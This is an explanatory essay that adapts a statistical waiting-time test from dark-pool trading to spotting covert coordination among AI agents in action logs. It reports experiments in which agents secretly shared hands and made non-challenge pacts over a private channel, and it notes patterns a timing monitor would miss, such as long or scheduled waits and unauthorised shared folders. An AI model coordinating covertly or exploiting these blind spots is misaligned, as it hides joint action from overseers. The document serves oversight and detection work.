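# Detecting covert coordination among AI agents from the timing of their actions: a test borrowed from dark trading venues

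## Dark trading venues, agent logs and random arrivals

People who oversee markets or computer systems often know when events happened but not why, and they want to work out from the times alone whether one party's action set off another's. For example, a fund buys shares in a private venue, and a moment later someone buys the same shares on the public exchange. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, looks at the result and plans again. One agent opens a file, and two seconds later another places an order. In both cases, the second event may be a reaction to the first, or it may have been about to happen anyway.

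Stock traders use a statistical test to judge whether two events that happen close together are related. They calculate how often so short a delay would occur if the events were unrelated, and suspect a connection if it would be rare. An overseer could run the same calculation on the records of a group of AI agents to look for unauthorized coordination. Markets and agent deployments are similar enough to make the idea worth taking seriously, but they differ in ways that matter at nearly every step of the test.

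### Dark venues and how they leak

A stock exchange displays its waiting orders, so anyone can see how many shares others want to buy or sell and at what prices. Traders call such a venue lit. A dark venue, or dark pool, keeps orders hidden until they trade. *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (Zhu, 2012) describes several designs. Many dark pools pair buyers with sellers at the midpoint of the best public buying and selling prices, while others run a full order book that outsiders can't see. In September 2009, 32 dark pools handled 7.9% of US share trading, and industry estimates put the figure at about 12% by mid-2011.

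The main reason to trade this way is to hide a large order. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy two million shares. If other traders find out, they can buy first, wait for the fund's demand to push the price up, and sell to it at the higher price. This is front-running, and Zhu says institutions took their large blocks to the early dark pools because they feared it. A dark pool gives the fund privacy but does not guarantee a trade, because an order fills only if somebody turns up on the other side.

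Traders can still detect a hidden order by trading with it. An algorithm often splits a large buy order into small slices and sends them out over hours, and anyone who trades with a slice learns that a buyer is there. Zhu mentions "pinging", which means sending out orders to see whether they trade, sometimes to learn whether a large hidden order is present. If a ping for a hundred shares fills at once in a venue that displayed no orders, that suggests a large hidden order, and three such fills in a row are stronger evidence. The pinger can then buy on the public exchange ahead of the rest of the order.

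A trade in a dark venue is a *dark fill*, and a trade that a public exchange reports is a *lit print*. Traders call it *information leakage*, or signalling, when a trade reveals to others that someone is working a larger order.

Some evidence suggests that small fills leak information. Zovko (2017), in *Navigating Dark Liquidity*, a paper from the Barclays trading desk in London, estimated from the bank's 2016 trades that the price moved against the trader by about one basis point (a hundredth of a per cent) within five seconds of dark fills of up to £5,000. After fills of more than £30,000 the average move was zero, probably because large fills cost too much for someone who only wants information. These are rough figures from one bank, and a price move is ambiguous, since a rival buying the same share pushes the price up just as a leak would. Traders also cannot simply refuse small fills,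 because many are good trades that come from other people's sliced-up orders. Zovko therefore proposed measuring how soon the next lit print follows each dark fill.

### What an agent's log holds

The trader sees their own fills and the public record of prints, but not what the counterparty had in mind. Someone overseeing AI agents can be in a similar position. They have an *action log*, which records what each agent did and when, without its reasoning or the content of its private messages.

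How much the log contains depends on who set it up. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does in units called spans, each with a start and end time. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still in development, require the name of each operation, such as invoking an agent or running a tool, and call for the agent's identifier, name and model where these are available. The chat history and system instructions are opt-in. The *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover calls to the model itself, carry a warning that messages are likely to include personal data. A company that keeps the defaults therefore records names and times but not the conversation.

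Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in their survey of research on agent logging, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. Logs usually hold plenty of operational detail, such as inputs, outputs and timings, but they record reasoning and the connections between agents less consistently. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can record what happened at both ends of an interaction without recording the interaction itself. An investigator who has only the two ends must infer the connection, and the time between them is one of the few clues available.

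An incomplete log can still be good enough for a timing test. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the actions an auditor needs to see: tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals, and handovers of work from one agent to another. It gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. An investigator can't use that log to establish what the agent did, but it may be enough to establish when the agent acted, provided the timestamps are right. The timestamps may not be reliable, because only two of the approaches surveyed in the paper gave the records any protection against undetected alteration.

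An overseer who has fuller records should read them before turning to statistics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning traces as well, including plans that the agent rejected. But developers can only do this for their own agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that when agents from several organisations interact, each organisation's logs and monitoring stay within that organisation and are not connected by default.

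Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, describes a procurement platform where supplier agents from competing firms submit bids. The operator cannot inspect the suppliers' models or private prompts. It can see only messages, tool calls and timing, and often not all of those. Even if some of the agents have agreed on who wins each round, each bid can look defensible on its own.

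Markets are easier to investigate in one respect, because every trade on a lit venue goes into a public record. No comparable record exists for the actions of AI agents, so an overseer may have no data on the agent that responded.

### Covert coordination and its neighbours

*Covert coordination* is joint action by agents that their overseers neither authorised nor were told about. In an experiment reported in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), competing agents played a bluffing game, and some used a private channel to tell their partners what hand they held, name opponents to target and promise not to challenge each other. No prompt had asked for such promises, and the agents labelled some of the messages secret. An overseer with only an action log of the game would have seen the moves and the time of each.

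Researchers define collusion in different ways. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, define it as undesired cooperation. *Colosseum* (2026) defines it as the pursuit of a secondary objective that differs from the group's main one. It also refers to the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Both definitions require judging aims or harm, and Idowu and colleagues list distinguishing useful cooperation from harmful collusion as an open challenge. Authorisation and disclosure are easier to check because overseers can look up what they permitted and what they were told about.

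They do have to look it up, because authorised teamwork can produce the same patterns in a log as covert coordination. In a common design, an orchestrator agent splits a job among worker agents, and at every handover one agent acts promptly after another. Use of a private channel doesn't prove collusion either. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) studies how to evaluate collusion monitors, and its innocent groups include agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents that refuse instructions to collude. A monitor that flags the first group has detected only the private channel.

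Agents can also arrive at the same behaviour separately. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that switch in large numbers to the same provider when its price drops, each responding to the price and not to the other agents. Pricing agents are less clear-cut. Several sellers' agents may each learn that undercutting does not pay, so that prices settle at a high level without any messages between the agents, which is known as tacit collusion. A timing test might well link these agents, because one seller's price rise can set off the next one's, but the signal is a public price and nothing has passed between them in secret. The overseer may still want to stop the collusion for other reasons.

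Agents could coordinate through steganography, which hides messages inside innocent-looking text. Finding those messages requires analyzing the text. A timing test ignores the text, so it can detect the effect of a hidden message even when nobody can decode it, provided the recipient acts soon afterwards. If the recipient acts three days later, or never, there is no short delay to detect.

### How long a wait to expect by chance

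We can judge whether a delay is suspiciously short only if we know how long delays are when the events are unrelated. The *trigger* is the event that starts the clock, such as a dark fill, and the *response* is the later event that stops it, such as the next lit print. The *waiting time* is the time between them. The *background rate* is how often responses occur when nothing links them to the trigger.

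The usual starting point is the *Poisson process*, a model in which events arrive independently at a given average rate. Suppose that lit prints come once a second on average, and that each second is divided into a thousand slices of a millisecond. Each slice then has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a print, whatever happened in the slices before it. The chance that ten slices in a row stay empty is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 0.99, so the chance that a print arrives within 10 milliseconds is about 0.01. For half a second, the same calculation with 500 slices gives about 0.39.

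Thinner and thinner slices turn this into an exact formula. If *m* is the average gap between responses, then

P(waiting time ≤ *t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

This is the exponential distribution. With *m* at one second, it gives the same probabilities, 0.01 for 10 milliseconds and 0.39 for half a second. Zovko explains the test with this case, in which a print 10 milliseconds after a dark fill would be surprising but one half a second after it would not. Half of the waits are shorter than 0.69 seconds, and a minority of long ones raise the mean to one second.

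There is a wrinkle in applying this to a dark fill. The fill lands somewhere in the middle of a gap between two prints, so one might expect the wait that remains to be shorter than a whole gap. That is how it works for a bus that comes every ten minutes on the dot: someone who turns up at random waits five minutes on average. In a Poisson process the remaining wait is just as long, on average, as a whole gap. The next slice has the same chance of containing a print whether the last print came a moment ago or five seconds ago. In symbols, for someone who has already waited a time *s*,

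P(waiting time > *s* + *t*, given that it is > *s*) = e^(−(*s*+*t*)/*m*) / e^(−*s*/*m*) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

and *s* has dropped out. Statisticians call this property *memorylessness*. It seems paradoxical until one notices that a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. For the trader it is a great convenience. They can learn the background rate from the ordinary gaps between prints, and then apply it to a clock that starts at any moment they like. An AI agent that a scheduler wakes every minute behaves like the bus, and for such an agent the convenience is gone.

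The 0.01 in the example is a *p-value*, the probability of a wait at least this short if nothing links the response to the trigger. Readers can easily mistake it for the probability that this particular print was a coincidence. If five of a thousand dark fills leak and draw a print within 10 milliseconds, about ten of the other 995 will also have a print within 10 milliseconds by luck. Only a third of the fifteen or so fills that look suspicious at the 0.01 level are then leaks. With fewer leaks the proportion would be lower, though every p-value would stay the same. Zovko therefore does not treat one surprising fill as reliable evidence.

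Even a delay that chance cannot explain is evidence only of a link in time, not of intent. Traders sometimes use a dark-lit sweep, an order that takes what is available in dark venues and on the public exchange in quick succession. A sweep can produce a dark fill and a lit print almost simultaneously without anyone having learned anything from the fill. Two agents carrying out the same instruction can leave the same pattern. Even when agents do react to each other, the log doesn't show what they were trying to achieve. Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove whether a language-model agent intended to coordinate or stumbled into a beneficial pattern.

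## The waiting-time test for leaking trades, step by step

### Why the price is a slow signal

A trader who suspects a leak would look at the price first. If a share keeps rising just after they buy some of it in a dark venue, somebody may have learned from the fills that more buying is coming. Traders call this movement *slippage*. To measure it, they record how far the price moves in the few seconds after each fill, count the move as positive if it makes the rest of the order more expensive, and average over many fills.

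The test needs a lot of fills, because share prices move all the time for other reasons. Zovko gives a rough calculation based on one day's trading in Lloyds Bank shares in March 2017. Each change in the public quotes moves the price up or down by about 3 basis points, and about three such changes occur for every trade. A trader who does 20% of the trading gets one fill for every five trades in the market, so about 15 price changes separate one fill from the next. Ups and downs partly cancel, so the typical size of the total move grows only with the square root of the number of changes, which gives 3 × √15, or about 12 basis points. The fill itself typically moves the price by about half a basis point.

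Averaging over *T* fills shrinks the noise to 12/√*T* basis points and leaves the effect at 0.5. The two are equal when

*T* = (12 / 0.5)² ≈ 570

After about 570 fills, the average slippage is as large as its standard error, which gives a t-statistic of 1. This is weak evidence, because a venue that leaked nothing would look at least this bad about one time in six. To reach the more usual standard of 2, the trader would need four times as many fills, or roughly 2,300, but an order that takes fifty fills is finished long before then.

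This estimate slightly understates how well slippage can detect a leak, because it includes all the noise between one fill and the next. A leak might move the price sooner than that. If the full half basis point showed up within a single quote change, with only 3 basis points of noise, 36 fills would give a t-statistic of 1 and 144 would give 2. That is about the best case for the method, and it is still slow for anyone hoping to react while the order is running.

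Slippage can also lead the trader to do the wrong thing. If their fills are leaking, they should trade more slowly or use another venue. But if a rival's buying pushed the price up, they should probably speed up, before it rises further. The time to the next lit print is more direct evidence of whether the fill triggered a reaction.

### From a wait to a p-value

When a dark fill comes in, the trader measures the time from the fill to the next lit print and compares it with the gaps between lit prints just before the fill. If they also trade on the public exchange, they have to remove their own trades from the record first, or they will mistake those trades for evidence of a leak.

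Call the wait *d*, the number of recent gaps *n*, and the average of those gaps *m*. If *m* were the true average, the exponential formula would give the probability of so short a wait. But the trader has estimated it from a handful of gaps, and the estimate could be off. The formula that allows for this is

P = 1 − (*nm* / (*nm* + *d*))^*n*

The derivation starts by laying the *n* gaps and the wait end to end. This gives a line of length *nm* + *d*, with *n* prints marking the boundaries between pieces. In a Poisson process, once we know the line's total length, each print is equally likely to be anywhere on it, independently of the others. This is true for any background rate, so we don't need to know it. For the last piece to be longer than *d*, all *n* prints must lie in the first *nm* of the line. Each does so with probability *nm*/(*nm* + *d*), so the probability that all of them do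 is that fraction to the power *n*. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of a wait of *d* or less.

Zovko reaches the same formula by a Bayesian route, averaging the exponential formula over all the background rates that could have produced the observed gaps. As *n* grows the estimate improves, and P approaches the familiar 1 − e^(−*d*/*m*). With an average gap of one second, the results are:

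| Wait after the dark fill | P from five recent gaps | P if the true average is known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 50 milliseconds | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 500 milliseconds | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 3 seconds | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The correction matters only for long waits, which are not suspicious. For short waits P is close to *d*/*m* with or without it, so a trader can run the test on as few as five gaps without many extra false alarms, as long as the prints follow a Poisson process. Whether a wait is suspicious also depends on how often prints have been coming in that share. A print 50 milliseconds after a fill has a P of about 0.05 if prints have been coming once a second, and about 0.39 if they have been coming ten times a second.

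The p-value in this test has to be P, but Zovko's paper defines it as 1 − P and treats low values as evidence of a leak. 1 − P is the probability of a *longer* wait than the one observed, and for a print 10 milliseconds after the fill it is 0.99. An overseer of AI agents who programmed the test as written would flag the agents that responded most slowly. The mistake is probably in the wording and not in the calculations, because the fills that Zovko reports as having values near zero are the ones that lit prints followed quickly. The paper also gives the background rate as 1/λ in one place and as λ in another. Writing everything in terms of the average gap *m* avoids this inconsistency.

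### Combining several fills

One surprising fill is not enough to act on, so the trader has to pool the evidence from several fills in the same venue. They can't simply multiply the p-values and treat the result as a p-value, because the product shrinks with each added fill even when none of the fills is surprising. Five unremarkable p-values of 0.5 multiply to about 0.03. Five p-values of 0.1 multiply to 0.00001, but to judge how strong that evidence is, the trader needs to know how small the product of five p-values would usually be by chance.

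The statistician Ronald Fisher worked this out in the 1920s. If the fills are not leaking and the background model is right, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In that case −2 ln *p* follows a well-known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Adding up this quantity for *k* independent fills gives

X = −2 (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₖ)

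which follows the chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom and has an average of 2*k*. The trader calculates X and looks up how often chance would produce a value at least that large.

Suppose that five fills in one venue each have a p-value of 0.1. Each contributes 4.6, so X is 23.0. If the venue leaked nothing, X would average 10 and would reach 23.0 with a probability of about 0.011. None of the five fills would have raised an alarm on its own at the usual 5% level, but together they are fairly strong evidence of a leak. The combined p-value falls with each fill, from 0.1 after one to 0.056 after two, 0.032 after three and 0.018 after four. It falls much faster when the individual p-values are smaller, and two of 0.01 combine to 0.001. Zovko thinks two or three fills could be enough in extreme cases, whereas a test based on slippage needs hundreds.

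A trader who gets an alarm can leave the venue, or stay and refuse small fills. Zovko also suggests checking whether the lit trades were buys or sells. If the trader is buying and the lit trades are also buys, the counterparty may be front-running the order. If the trader is buying and the lit trades are sells, the trader has probably met a dark-lit sweep by a large seller. The trader may then get a better price by waiting, because the seller is likely to push the price down.

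In Fisher's method, one tiny p-value can outweigh all the others, and a sweep can produce one. Suppose a sweep causes a lit print a tenth of a millisecond after a dark fill, in a share that normally trades once a second. The p-value is 0.0001. If the next four fills in the venue are ordinary, with p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is still 0.008, lower than for the five fills at 0.1. The trader meant to wait for several suspicious fills but has in effect reacted to one. It would be sensible to check whether the test still raises an alarm without the most extreme fill.

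The method also depends on the p-values being independent. If a trader gets five dark fills within a few milliseconds and one lit print follows them all, they have five short waits but only one coincidence. Treating the waits as five separate pieces of evidence could turn a p-value of about 0.1 into one of 0.011. Fills in quick succession also share many of the recent gaps used to estimate the background, so an error in that estimate shifts all their p-values in the same direction. A trader can count such a cluster as a single fill, or use a later version of Fisher's method that allows for correlated p-values.

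Neuroscientists have long used a similar measure, called *Poisson surprise*, to find bursts in the firing of neurons. They trace it to Legéndy and Salcman (1985), in *Bursts and recurrences of bursts in the spike trains*. *A comparison of computational methods for detecting bursts in neuronal spike trains* defines it as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of at least as many spikes as were observed in the same length of time, given the neuron's average rate over the whole recording. Fisher's statistic adds up the same kind of quantity. Picking out the most surprising stretch of a long recording makes chance bursts look significant. In *Detection and evaluation of bursts and rate onsets*, Ito, Lucrezia and colleagues (2019) developed a stricter version that takes the most surprising run of intervals and calculates how unusual that maximum is. The original measure is still used, for example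 in *The long-term impact of neonatal hypoxic-ischemic brain injury on neural dynamics*, a study of mice.

### What the Barclays data showed

Zovko tried the test on past Barclays trades from April to October 2016, in the 100 London shares where the bank had the most fills. All the trades came from an algorithm that traded only in dark venues, so the algorithm itself can't have produced the lit prints.

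Zovko first sorted the fills by p-value and looked at the price five seconds after each one. Fills with p-values near zero had about three times as much slippage as fills that showed no sign of a leak. Slippage is measured relative to the direction of the dark order, so the price tended to move in that direction. A burst of unrelated trading would not explain this by itself, because if the lit trades were as likely to be buys as sells, their effects would tend to cancel in the average. Front-running would explain it, but so would a rival trading a similar order.

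Almost 50% of all fills had a p-value below 0.05. Only about 20% of fills above £30,000 did, and raising the minimum size further did not reduce that share. This fits the idea that traders looking for information prefer small fills.

The last result is the closest to how a trader would use the test. Zovko selected orders that took more than 15 fills and applied Fisher's method to the first five fills of each, because a trader would want to change course soon after an alarm. Slippage over the whole order, measured from the price of the first fill, was roughly 30% higher in the orders the test flagged at the 5% level.

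Zovko's abstract presents this as an improvement of about 30%, but the figure comes from a trading desk's backtest in which nobody acted on the alarms. It compares orders that looked bad early on with orders that did not. A fast-moving market makes some orders expensive and might also cause them to draw many quick lit prints. Leaving the venue would not have made those orders cheaper. The two measurements also overlap, because an order's average price includes its first five fills. In an order of 16 fills, those are nearly a third of the total, and their cost had already been incurred by the time of the alarm. To learn whether the alarms save money, a bank would have to act on a random selection of them and ignore the rest.

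Zovko seems to care most about access to more trades, but the backtest could not measure this benefit. A trader using a fill-by-fill test could accept small fills everywhere and stop only where the evidence turned bad. Historical data can't show which trades that trader would have obtained.

### Leaks or a busy market

The 50% figure deserves more skepticism than the paper gives it. If the background model is right, the test should flag 5% of fills that leak nothing. It would then flag half of all fills only if at least 47% of them leaked, or more if the test misses some leaks. That is possible, since the algorithm accepted small fills and many firms were looking for large orders. The other explanation is that lit prints often come soon after dark fills for reasons unrelated to leaks.

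Zovko found no average slippage after fills of more than £30,000, yet the test flagged about 20% of them. If most of those flags are false alarms, the actual false alarm rate is closer to 20% than to 5%. The extra 30 percentage points among fills of all sizes could still be real leaks. This inference is rough because leaks and sweeps push the price in opposite directions, so their effects could cancel in the average. Large fills may also happen at different times or in different shares from small ones.

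It is easy to see how false alarms could arise. The test assumes that a dark fill happens at a random moment as far as the lit market is concerned, and sometimes the lit market causes the fill. Dark pools take their prices from the public exchange, and the update arrives slightly late. When the public price jumps, a fast trader can buy or sell in the dark pool at the old price before it changes. Aquilina, Foley and colleagues (2023), in *Sharks in the dark*, studied this with regulatory data on 114 UK shares from 2014 and 2015. At least 4% of dark trading took place at out-of-date prices, and in 83% of those cases a high-frequency trader had sent the order that triggered the trade. (Matching orders at random moments, as one UK venue did, protected the slower traders.)

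A fill at an out-of-date price happens while the lit market is already moving, so another print is likely to follow soon even if nobody learned anything from the fill. Zovko recognises part of this problem and treats a lit print just before a dark fill as a sign of an out-of-date price. Such fills give traders a good reason to avoid the venue whether or not information leaked, but they are false alarms in a test for leaks. They are too rare to explain a flag rate of 50%, if the 4% figure is roughly right, but a market event can also produce both a fill and a print in other ways.

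Public trading also comes in bursts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports, from exchange message data, that firms race to trade on the same obvious opportunity about once a minute in each FTSE 100 share. These races most often last 5 to 10 millionths of a second and account for about 20% of trading volume. A Poisson process with an average gap of one second would almost never produce prints so close together.

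Zovko estimates the background rate from only a few recent trades. The trader then doesn't have to assume a constant rate all day, because the estimate follows the market as it speeds up and slows down. The estimate is noisy, but Zovko argues that the noise matters less because the trader repeats the test over many fills. On this view, the trader doesn't need a more complicated model such as a Hawkes process, in which each trade temporarily makes further trades more likely. *Transform Analysis for Hawkes Processes with Applications in Dark Pool Trading* (2017), however, calls that model a natural choice for clustered dark trades.

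The defence works for slow changes, such as the rush at the end of the trading day, but not for changes faster than the estimate can follow. Suppose prints have been coming once a second and the trader uses the last ten gaps. News arrives, prints start coming every 50 milliseconds on average, and the same news brings a counterparty to the trader's dark order. The average of the last ten gaps is still one second, so any wait below about 51 milliseconds gets a p-value under 0.05. At the new rate, 64% of waits are that short, so most fills at the start of such a burst would look like leaks.

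Repeating the test doesn't correct a wrong background rate either, because the error always goes in the same direction. Errors in both directions would tend to cancel out, but this one makes every p-value a little too small, and Fisher's method accumulates it. Suppose that lit prints come a little over four times as fast after dark fills as the recent gaps would suggest, only because both happen more often in busy moments. The test would then flag 20% of innocent fills, as it may have done with the large ones. If the trader combines five fills at a time, it would flag about 70% of innocent venues.

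### Which venues leak

Later research supports the idea that some venues leak more than others. *Differential access to dark markets and execution outcomes* (Brugler and Comerton-Forde, 2025) studied about 185 million dark trades in Australia between January 2017 and September 2019. Australia's exchange-run dark pools must admit everybody, while its broker-run pools can exclude high-frequency traders or let customers avoid them. If high-frequency traders use small fills to detect large orders, trades in the exchange-run pools should leak more.

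Most of the trades took place at the midpoint of the public prices, so the data didn't show which side was the large order. Brugler and Comerton-Forde measured how far the price moved in either direction after each trade, allowing for the share, the day, the size of the trade and the state of the market. In the first minute, the price moved about 1 basis point less after trades in brokers' pools than after trades in exchanges' pools. The average move was about 6 basis points. The gap remained after five minutes but was gone after half an hour. They take this to mean that both kinds of trade carried the same information, but that it leaked faster from the exchanges' pools.

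Sweeps could have distorted the comparison, since an order in an exchange's pool can go straight on to the lit market. However, the results were similar after dropping every dark trade that had a lit trade in the same millisecond. A trader using Zovko's test could apply the same filter, but would then miss any leak that somebody exploited within a millisecond.

Customers of different brokers might also have different kinds of orders, and orders that move the price more might simply end up in the exchanges' pools. Three brokers closed their pools during the period, apparently because of regulatory risk rather than the pools' performance, and had to send their dark orders to the exchanges' pools. Brugler and Comerton-Forde matched these orders with similar trades in the brokers' pools that stayed open. In all three cases, the price moved less after the trades in the brokers' pools, by 0.83,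 0.37 and 0.25 basis points. The largest figure is the least reliable, because a further check suggested that the broker's mix of orders may have changed when its pool closed.

Other comparisons suggest that high-frequency traders are responsible. In brokers' pools that banned high-frequency traders, the price moved about 0.8 basis points less after a trade than in brokers' pools that only let customers avoid them. The difference between exchanges' and brokers' pools was also nearly twice as large for small trades as for large ones, which agrees with what Zovko found in London.

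The result closest to Zovko's test is that lit volume in the minute after a dark trade was about A$5,000 higher if the trade had taken place in an exchange's pool, compared with an average of about A$39,000. The lit trades were also more one-sided, as one would expect if somebody had learned the large order's direction. Because this compares two kinds of dark trade, market events that affect both equally cancel out, which they do not in Zovko's test. However, Brugler and Comerton-Forde counted trading over the whole minute and did not time the first print after each dark trade. Their results make it more believable that dark fills set off lit trades, but they don't show how many of the quick prints in the Barclays data were leaks.

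## Choosing which events to time in an agent log

In Zovko's test, the trigger is always the trader's own dark fill and the response is always the next lit print. An overseer of AI agents has a log of file reads, searches, messages, orders and database queries, and has to decide which actions to treat as the trigger and the response, which agent should come first, and how soon a response must come to count.

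### Deciding before looking

The overseer should settle all of this before looking at the data. Suppose they suspect that agent A is passing information to agent B, which performs 20 kinds of action, each about once an hour at random times. In a day's log, they notice that B changed a price 10 seconds after A opened a contract. B changes prices about once an hour, so the p-value is about 0.003.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the overseer would have been just as struck by any of B's other 19 kinds of action. B acts every three minutes on average, so the probability that it does something within 10 seconds after a given action of A's is about 0.05. If A acted 30 times that day, the probability of at least one such coincidence is 0.81. An overseer who searches this way will therefore find a p-value of 0.003 on about four days out of five, even if the agents act independently.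 An overseer who would also accept B acting just *before* A will find one on 96% of days.

An overseer who doesn't know what to look for can search old logs for patterns. They should then write down the trigger, response, direction and window of any pattern they find, and test it on records they haven't seen. A real link should show up again in those records, unlike most coincidences.

The best trigger is an event that the other agent has no authorised way of learning about. On a procurement platform with sealed bids, for example, the trigger could be one supplier's bid, and the response could be a rival's change to its own bid. If the bids were public, a quick change would be ordinary competition. The response should be an action that the information would help with and that the agent rarely takes otherwise, because a common action will often follow the trigger by chance. The overseer should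 also test separately whether agent A informs agent B and whether B informs A.

An overseer could rule out some pairs of agents by mapping which ones can affect each other. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for attacks that spread from agent to agent. The monitor first maps which agents could influence which others through messages, shared memory, tools or the execution of tasks, then estimates influence only between agents that the map connects. An overseer's map should include everything the agents can technically reach, such as a shared folder that nobody intended for messages, because covert coordination is likely to use channels that a map of authorised connections would leave out.

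### What the overseer can see

A trader knows exactly when their own order was filled and can compare that time with a single public stream of trades. An overseer is usually comparing two actions taken by others, and may not know which of an agent's many actions matters.

How much an overseer can see depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation running every agent in a system controls all of it, so its overseer can log both the trigger and the response. In a marketplace shared by several organisations, each has only its own logs and what the marketplace publishes. On the open internet, there may be no central authority to ask for the rest.

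A company is closest to the trader's position when its own agent's action is the trigger. If its agent submits a sealed bid and a rival's public offer changes a few seconds later, the company knows the exact time of the bid and can test whether the change came too soon. It can repeat the test with every bid it makes, but it can only find leaks of its own information. If two other suppliers are sharing their bids, only the marketplace operator has the data to detect it.

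### How long agents take to react

Trading systems can react in millionths of a second. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) found that in four US shares, the gaps between order book events cluster near 29 microseconds, roughly the time a message takes to travel from the exchange to a trader and back. About a quarter of events follow the previous one too quickly to be reactions to it.

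Some market reactions are slower, so even in a market the right window depends on which reaction one is looking for. *OpenMarket* (2026) compares price records from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Polymarket, a prediction market. Paired updates on the two were typically 16 milliseconds apart, but after a large move on Binance, Polymarket's quotes took a median of about 347 milliseconds to follow.

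AI agents are far slower. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of about 357,000 steps from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. A step is one call to the model plus any tools it sets off.

| | Median | Slowest 10% take at least | Slowest 1% take at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's share of one step | 4.9 seconds | 20 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
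| Tools' share of one step | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| A whole request from a user | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |

An agent that learns of a trigger normally needs at least one model call before it can act. A call takes about 5 seconds, which is at least half a million times as long as a typical race between traders in London shares.

If B acts 50 milliseconds after the trigger, its model almost certainly had no time to read about it. The two agents may have been following the same schedule or agreed on a time in advance, or B may have written a script that watches for the trigger and reacts in milliseconds. The overseer can set a minimum delay of, say, two seconds and time the first response after that, but should examine any earlier responses separately. If the responses follow a Poisson process, the usual formula still works from the later starting point, because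 the process is memoryless.

Slow reactions are also harder to tell from chance. In the earlier example of a print 10 milliseconds after a dark fill, an unrelated print would come first only 1% of the time. Suppose instead that B takes 38 seconds to react, and also performs the same kind of action about once a minute for unrelated reasons. An unrelated action will come before the real reaction, and be timed in its place, 47% of the time. When the reaction does come first, its p-value is 0.47, which is no evidence of coordination. For a 38-second reaction to get a p-value of 0.01, B would have to perform that kind of action only about once an hour.

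The overseer may prefer to check whether any response came within a fixed window. If B's reaction times match the times for user requests in the table, a one-minute window will catch more than half of B's reactions and a 6.4-minute window will catch 90%. If unrelated responses occur once an hour, the shorter window will contain one by chance about 2% of the time and the longer window about 10%. Nobody has measured how long agents take to react to covert information, so these windows are only a starting point.

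An agent's speed can change from one moment to the next. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that model calls within a single run of a coding agent differed in duration by a factor of up to 30, largely because some had much more text to read or write. Other people's requests can also slow an agent down. When a short request shared a server with two very long ones, the model took 80% longer to produce each piece of text.

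Agents also spend a lot of time waiting. Chang and colleagues examined one day of records from 35,037 sessions with a coding agent in commercial use. Half of the sessions were active for no more than about 20% of their duration. Most pauses lasted 1 to 10 minutes, while the agent waited for a person's approval, another agent's result or a new instruction. Some agents also had to stop to summarise their history when it grew too long for the model, which took 156 seconds on average. An agent could receive covert information during any of these delays and be unable to act on it until the delay ended.

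Anyone taking reaction times from a benchmark should first check how it handles time. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) runs the same tasks with a real clock, a clock that stops while the model is thinking, and a clock that advances by a fixed amount for each piece of text. Only the real clock includes server delays. By default, *CoworkerBench* (2026) advances its clock by a fixed amount for each model turn, so that fast and slow models face the same simulated day. It also cites a result from another benchmark, Gaia2, where removing thinking time raised one model's score on time-sensitive tasks from 0% to 34.4%. Waiting times from a simulation with a stopped clock would be much too short for a real deployment.

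Agents can also choose how long to wait. In *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents decided how long to sleep before checking on a job in a simulated computing cluster, and they learned to time their checks well. They may be less reliable elsewhere, since *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents keep failing at tasks involving time even when they have timestamps.

A wait can itself carry information. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) tested models on the card game *The Mind*. Two players hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and must play them all in ascending order without communicating. A player with a low card should play early, so a partner's silence suggests that their cards are high. The leading models' play best matched a strategy based on this inference. If two agents coordinated this way, the informative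 waits could be long, in which case a test for short waits would miss them. But the models in the experiment knew the rules and were openly cooperating, mostly with simple programmed partners. None adapted efficiently to its partner during the game, which suggests that agents would find it harder to improvise such a code in secret.

### An agent that wakes every half hour

Some agents do nothing until a scheduler wakes them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has a scheduler called a *heartbeat*, which by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist.

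Suppose that agent A opens a confidential file at a random moment, and that agent B wakes every 30 minutes and always does some work. B's next wake-up could be a second away or half an hour away, and every wait in between is equally likely. If A passed on what was in the file, B acts on it at that wake-up. If A passed on nothing, B wakes at the same moment and does its routine work. With *t* in minutes, both cases give

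P(waiting time ≤ *t*) = *t*/30

A wait of one minute is therefore no more suspicious than a wait of 29.

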